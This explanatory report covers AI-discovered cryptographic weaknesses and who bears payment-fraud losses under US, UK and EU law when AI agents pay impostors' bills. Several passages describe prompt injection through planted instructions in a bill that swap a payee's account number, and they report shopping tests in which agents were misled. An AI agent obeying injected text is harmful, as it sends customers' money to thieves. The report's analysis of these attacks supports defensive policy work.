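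On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The AI models did not create these weaknesses, which come from the mathematics itself and were there from the start. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public.

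They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and exact timelines. They also did not say whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, or how much computing power an attack would take. Without those facts, nobody outside the small group that has seen the findings can work out which payments are at risk, or when.

The public clues are suggestive but weak. Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop accepting ECDSA P-256 keys from certification authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. Johnson (2026) noted in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that Google gave no reason and mentioned no other type of key. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, says the company was briefed. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he told people to assume that anything using RSA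 or elliptic curves was affected.

Other evidence suggests that modern encryption has not collapsed. The National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on 2 December that told operators of sensitive US networks to remove several unapproved cryptographic methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance did not describe those methods as broken and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. The agency would be unlikely to suggest that if it thought large RSA keys had failed. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

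The elliptic curve clue matters for identity because most passkeys use ECDSA P-256, and mobile licences and European wallets can use it too. If that algorithm were the weak one, the credentials that banks are adopting against deepfakes would need a different algorithm soon after launch. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised officials for leaving the public to guess. Secrecy denies attackers a starting point, but it also keeps a bank with a limited budget from knowing which of its systems to fix first.

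### The replacement standards

NIST approved its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024. They rest on different mathematical problems, and according to the companies' statement the new findings do not affect them, though this does not rule out other weaknesses. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, which underlie two of the standards, including the main new signature method. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this kind. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards, and Johnson reported that an attack would almost certainly need a quantum computer and nearly unimaginable computing power.

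NIST also has a signature standard that relies only on hashes and would remain secure if lattice-based signatures were broken, but its signatures are larger. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, compared with at least 2,420 bytes for a lattice-based signature and at least 7,856 bytes for a hash-based one. A phone can handle any of these, but the difference matters for a payment card's chip or a network that carries thousands of signed messages a second.

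In comments that Willison (2026) posted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green saw an advantage in AI learning to attack cryptography just as the world was choosing new algorithms. In the best case, he argued, people would have more reason to trust the algorithms that withstood its attacks. This seems right for schemes like HAWK, which failed before anyone depended on it, but it is less reassuring for algorithms already built into billions of devices.

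The official timetable may be in the wrong order for payments. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan to discourage RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Federal agencies must protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems by 2030, and signatures by 2031.

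Encryption comes first because spies can store secret messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer, whereas nobody can use a future machine to forge a login today. But if the new weaknesses let ordinary computers forge signatures, replacing signatures would become urgent at once. NIST said on 3 December that it was planning a faster schedule.

### What forged signatures would mean for payments

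The damage would depend on whose signature someone could forge. With one customer's key, a thief could log in as her and approve payments up to her limit. With a licensing office's key, the thief could issue valid licences to people who don't exist, exposing every bank that accepted them. A banking software supplier's key would be worse still, because a forged update could reach many banks and look genuine to all of them. The licensing office and the supplier are also easier targets in one respect, because their public keys are openly available, while the public key for a customer's passkey normally stays with the bank.

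Banks would still have their caps, delays and fraud monitoring, none of which depend on signatures. Cryptocurrencies have far fewer such safeguards. A signature authorises a bitcoin payment, and no bank can question the payment or refund the owner. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that bitcoin signatures use elliptic curves, and that the companies did not say whether the flaws affect these curves.

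Forgery would also make signatures weaker evidence. If a thief can sign as the customer, the customer can plausibly deny payments she did make, and a court can't tell forged payments from genuine ones by the signature alone. Old records would be open to doubt too, because a forger could backdate a new mandate by three years. A bank can protect its existing records by having an independent party timestamp them with a newer algorithm while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

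The same reasoning applies to customers' keys. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to swap algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A bank can make the swap with little effort if it acts early. A customer's phone can create a new key and sign it with the old one, and she may notice only a request for her fingerprint.

If the cryptography behind passkeys is broken, a customer's old key no longer proves who they are, and the bank has to identify everyone again using the faces and documents that passkeys were meant to replace. Thieves would use deepfakes to pose as customers during these checks. If one in 20 of a bank's 10 million customers needed 20 minutes with a member of staff, the work would occupy about 100 full-time employees for a year.

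## Who bears the losses, and what do regulators require?

When a customer denies making a payment, someone has to bear the loss even if nobody can prove what happened. Under payment law, the first question is usually whether she authorised the payment. Her bank generally has to refund a payment she didn't authorise, but she generally bears the loss on one she did, unless a special rule for scams applies.

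Agents make that question much harder. Suppose a customer gives an agent access to her bank account and asks it to pay her builder. An impostor emails a bill in the builder's name with different account details, and the agent sends $2,000. She allowed the agent to use the account and wanted to pay her builder, but she never chose to pay the impostor.

### A stolen login and a deceived customer

The law is clearest when a thief steals a customer's password and makes the payment himself. In the United States, Regulation E covers consumers' electronic transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*). The official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, includes transfers by someone who got the consumer's card or code through fraud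 (*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*). Even a careless consumer loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if she reports it later, unless she leaves a false payment on her statement unreported for more than 60 days.

British and EU banks must also refund unauthorised payments, but a customer who was grossly negligent can end up bearing the whole loss. In October 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the case of a Polish customer who had typed her login into a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The bank had refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. According to the ruling, *Payment services* (2026), the bank had to refund her at once and could then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence.

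If the impostor instead persuades the customer to send the $2,000 herself, her bank owes her nothing, because under Regulation E she initiated the transfer. Americans are protected if the same lie leads them to read out a security code that the thief uses to make the payment himself.

Britain has required banks to refund most such victims since 7 October 2024. The rule covers bank transfers within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund, from which up to £100 can be deducted. A customer who lost £1,500 might get back £1,400, with each bank paying £700. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose this protection, unless she was vulnerable to the scam.

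The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is narrower. The agreed text, the European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), requires a full refund when a scammer poses as the consumer's own bank, through channels that appear to be the bank's, and manipulates her into paying. She must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund her or justify a refusal. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) points out that this does not cover a scammer who poses as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser, and it wouldn't cover one who poses as a builder either.

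The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the member states' governments adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to none. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of it applies 21 months after it enters into force, so if it is published in January, the refund rule will start in about November 2028.

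| What happened | US | UK | EU, under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used her stolen login | Bank pays, less $50 or $500 | Bank pays, less up to £35 | Bank pays, less up to €50 |
| An impostor deceived her into paying | She pays | The two banks pay, less up to £100 | She pays, unless the impostor posed as her bank |
| An impostor deceived her agent | She probably pays | Unclear | Depends on how the impostor did it |

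The table assumes that she was not grossly negligent and reported the loss in time. It covers only consumers. Companies get much less protection, although the British scam rule includes very small businesses and charities.

### When the agent is deceived

Under Regulation E, if a customer gives her card or code to someone who then exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's examples of such a person are a family member and a co-worker.

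This rule fits software awkwardly because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent's maker as the person she gave access to, or treat the agent as a tool she used to make the payment herself. Either way, she would probably bear the loss. Her best argument would be that the impostor initiated the transfer, for example by planting an instruction in the bill. The agent's maker could be liable instead if it issues its own card or code for accessing her account and has no agreement with her bank, because Regulation E then applies to the maker too.

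In Britain the customer could be refused a refund under both the rule on unauthorised payments and the rule on scams. Her bank could argue that she authorised the payment when she authorised the agent to pay bills. It could also argue that the scam rule covers only the deception of a consumer, and that the impostor deceived only her software. She could take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and might not let the bank rely on both arguments.

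Under the EU text, a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. A prompt injection that replaces the builder's account number with a thief's seems to meet this test. A simple false bill is harder to fit, because the customer had asked the agent to pay her bills and no one altered the payment it made. Her bank might also argue that giving an agent her password was grossly negligent. The special refund for bank impersonation might not apply if only her agent read the false message from "the bank", because the refund requires that someone manipulated the consumer.

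Liability is clearer if the agent's maker holds an EU licence to initiate payments for customers. The customer's bank must then refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the licensed company must compensate the bank if it was responsible. The company must also prove that the payment was authorised and that nothing went wrong on its side. It may not change the amount or the payee. If an agent simply logs in with the customer's password, the bank has no such claim to compensation.

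Two other parts of the regulation could help her even if the payment counts as authorised. Her bank must monitor the transfer for fraud before sending it, and the receiving bank must do the same before releasing the money. If her bank can't show her that both did so, it has to refund her. Her bank must also check whether the payee's name matches the account number, and refund a transfer that goes wrong because it failed to check. Banks in the euro area already run this check on euro transfers, and the requirement extends to all transfers six months after the main rules start. The check might well have exposed the false builder, but the bank would show the warning to whoever was making the payment, and would have done its duty even if the agent ignored it.

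The burden of proof matters as much as these definitions. Under the EU text, the bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and correct authentication does not necessarily prove it. A signed mandate would be useful evidence for either side. But the regulation also weakens the protection that the Court of Justice had just confirmed. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence will no longer have to refund the customer before disputing the claim. It can investigate for up to 15 business days and then refuse the refund.

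### Who has a reason to prevent fraud?

A company that bears a loss has a financial reason to prevent it. It will pay for a fraud control, on financial grounds alone, if

its share of the losses × fraud prevented > cost of the control.

Suppose a bank can prevent $3 million of fraud a year by spending $1 million on checking payments to new payees. The checks are worth the cost, and a bank that bears all fraud losses will pay for them. But a bank that bears only a quarter of the losses won't, because it would save $750,000, which is less than the checks cost.

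EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that payment companies in Ireland recorded €112.7 million of fraud losses in 2025, and that their customers bore €84 million, or about three quarters. A quarter is therefore a realistic estimate of the share that companies bear. Banks have other reasons to prevent fraud, including their reputation and pressure from supervisors, so a calculation based only on their share of losses understates what they will spend on prevention.

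Under the British split, each bank bears half the loss, which is enough to justify the check in the example. The split also gives the receiving bank, which let the thief open or use an account, a reason to look more closely at its customers. But if the check cost $2 million, neither bank would buy it alone, even though it would prevent $3 million of fraud, so they would have to share the cost.

Generous refunds may also make customers less careful. The £100 deduction and the exception for gross negligence are meant to limit this. In 2025, the first full year of compulsory refunds, British losses from impersonation fell while losses from investment fraud rose. The refund rule covers many payments of both kinds, so these totals do not show whether it made banks more careful or customers less careful.

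For customers who use AI agents, being careful includes choosing one that is hard to deceive. If banks always refunded their losses, customers could choose the most convenient agent and ignore this risk. But few customers could judge how easily an agent is deceived, so it would be harsh to make them bear the losses.

### Should platforms and AI developers pay?

Banks see only the last step of most scams, the payment. By then, the scammer may have found the victim through an advertisement on a social network, called her over a phone company's lines and written the script with an AI model. The social network, the phone company and the AI company could each have interrupted the fraud, but normally none of them has to refund her.

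The EU regulation makes a limited exception for online platforms. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform has to compensate a bank for refunds that result from fraudulent content if the platform was informed of the content and failed to remove it. This gives banks good reason to send warnings and platforms good reason to act on them, but platforms have less reason to search for scams that nobody has reported.

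The exception is also limited to money that the bank had to refund because a payment was unauthorised or a scammer impersonated the bank. A victim who sends money to a scammer after seeing a false investment advertisement usually has no right to a refund, so the platform owes nothing. This is a large gap, because investment scams account for most of the losses that Americans link to AI. The regulation tries to prevent such scams by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to refuse advertisements for regulated financial services unless the advertiser shows that it is authorised.

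Regulators can also act against platforms directly. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). Such a case may change how a platform behaves, but it doesn't reimburse victims.

Phone and internet companies must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation, including faked caller numbers. They must also set up channels for exchanging information with banks. The rule that makes platforms compensate banks does not apply to phone and internet companies.

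The regulation places no special liability on AI developers. The strongest reason to give them some is that they can improve a model for every customer at once. In Louck and colleagues' shopping tests, GPT-5.5 was misled 41% of the time and Claude Opus 5 1% of the time. As an illustration, if the models received 1,000 false bills for $2,000 each and paid them at those rates, GPT-5.5 would pay $820,000 and Claude Opus 5 would pay $20,000. A company that had to refund the losses would soon prefer Claude Opus 5.

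The developer of an AI model often can't see the payment, the customer's mandate or the limits on her account. Another company may have built the agent, connected it to her bank and decided when it must ask her for approval. If the model is free to download, its developer may not know that the agent exists. A developer that faced unlimited claims might respond by blocking ordinary payments. Banks would also have less reason to run their own checks if they could pass every loss on to developers.

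The case against the developer is even weaker when a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email. The developer may have had no practical way to tell the email from a genuine bill, and the criminal could have used another model or written it himself.

When an agent is deceived, the company that supplies it to the customer seems better placed to bear the loss than the model's developer, unless they are the same company. The supplier chooses the model, tools and default limits, and could demand compensation from the developer by contract. The customer's bank should still refund her first, because she can't wait for the companies to settle their dispute. EU rules already work this way for licensed payment companies. The main difficulty is that a small supplier may be unable to pay, so it would need insurance or reserves before it could connect to accounts.

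Ordinary product law won't compensate for these losses. New EU rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not money transferred to a thief. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Contracts are unlikely to help either, since the agent's maker usually writes the terms. At Robinhood, for example, customers bear the risk of what their agents do.

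### What supervisors ask of banks

Supervisors try to prevent losses by telling financial firms how to manage their systems. The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices are the broadest international advice on AI. The table groups them as the Board's June consultation did and adds what each group could mean for a bank that handles the false builder's bill.

| Practices | What the financial firm should do | What it could mean for the $2,000 payment |
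|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Set direction from the board, write policies for AI risks, make responsibilities clear, and keep learning | A named manager answers for the AI that screens payments |
| 5 to 10 | Assess the risk of each use, choose a suitable model, keep data accurate, understand its decisions, test it and oversee it | The bank tests whether its fraud software notices payments by deceived agents |
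| 11 | Include AI in cyber exercises and share information | The bank rehearses an attack through customers' agents and warns other banks |
| 12 | Manage suppliers, including the danger of relying on too few | The bank knows whose model it uses and can work without it |

The practices are voluntary, and firms that are small or use AI only for minor tasks may need only some of them. National supervisors could still put some pressure on banks to follow the practices by asking about them during inspections.

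The main limitation of the 12 practices is that they apply only to AI that a financial firm adopts. They cover a bank's fraud software but not a customer's agent, which the bank did not adopt and whose maker may not be a financial firm. A bank could follow all 12 and still have no reliable way to learn that an agent made a payment.

The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty also places a binding general duty on British banks to avoid causing foreseeable harm to ordinary customers. As agents are deceived more often, banks will find it harder to argue that the resulting losses were unforeseeable. But this duty, too, applies to regulated financial firms and not to developers of general-purpose models.

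### No common duty to identify an agent

EU law comes closest to requiring agents to identify themselves. A licensed company that initiates payments must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank therefore knows which company sent the request, but not whether a person or an AI model chose the payee. To stop banks from obstructing competitors, the law also bars them from checking the consent that the customer gave the company.

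Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule seems to cover an agent that phones a bank's call centre, but it doesn't cover one that logs in to the bank's website, because that agent deals only with software. Regulation E has no equivalent rule for either case.

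Criminals would ignore a legal duty, but makers of legitimate agents would have a reason to comply, especially if the law also required banks to accept identified agents that meet a security standard.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Suppose a flaw in one popular agent leads it to pay 10,000 false bills from accounts at 100 banks. The total loss is $20 million, but each bank sees only 100 disputed payments of $2,000 each. The banks' own systems worked correctly, so they may have no technical incident to report. The agent's maker is best placed to see the pattern, but probably has no duty to tell a financial supervisor.

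Several laws require reports of some kind, each for a different purpose.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, since January 2025 | Financial firms | Major incidents in their computer systems | First notice within four hours of classing the incident as major |
| US bank regulators' rule, since 2022 | Banks | Computer incidents that seriously disrupt their services, or probably will | 36 hours |
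| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Developers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's maker | Serious incidents | 15 days in most cases |
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days in most cases |
| New EU payment regulation | Payment companies | Fraud totals, refunds and refused refunds | At least once a year |

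The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems would miss most cases of this kind. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets credit or public benefits, but it excludes software that only confirms a person is who they say they are and software that detects financial fraud. It doesn't include agents that pay household bills either. A serious incident generally involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and it is doubtful that many small thefts would qualify. A 2026 amendment also postponed the main duties for makers of high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

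California's law is aimed at catastrophic risks, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone, so it would not normally cover a false payment.

The 10,000 payments are therefore most likely to appear in the annual fraud figures, but mixed in with every other kind of fraud. The EU's banking authority must draft detailed reporting standards within a year of the regulation entering into force. It could add a field for payments made by agents, though banks could fill it in reliably only if agents identified themselves. The regulation also requires banks to share information about suspected fraudsters with one another, which could expose the receiving accounts much sooner than the annual figures would.

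Cross-sector reporting would also help with incidents outside banking. OpenAI sent its late warning about the Australian Medicare portal to an inbox for public tips. A shared reporting office could have passed such a warning to the right agency, but only if the law required the developer to send one.

### Suppliers beyond the supervisors' reach

Banks remain responsible for the services they buy, but a supervisor that can inspect only the bank may learn little about a supplier that hundreds of banks share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act addresses this by letting financial authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical, which already include major cloud providers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that the framework could eventually cover specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial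 Oversight* (2026). Britain has had similar powers over critical suppliers since January 2025.

This would be useful if many banks relied on one model to screen payments or check documents, but it would do less about the agents that customers choose themselves. An agent with 10 million users could send payments from accounts at every large bank without its maker supplying anything to those banks, so a law about banks' suppliers would not cover it. A rule requiring a licence to initiate payments would, because it depends on what the maker does for customers. Regulators would still have to decide when software that a customer runs on her own computer counts as a payment service rather than her own tool.
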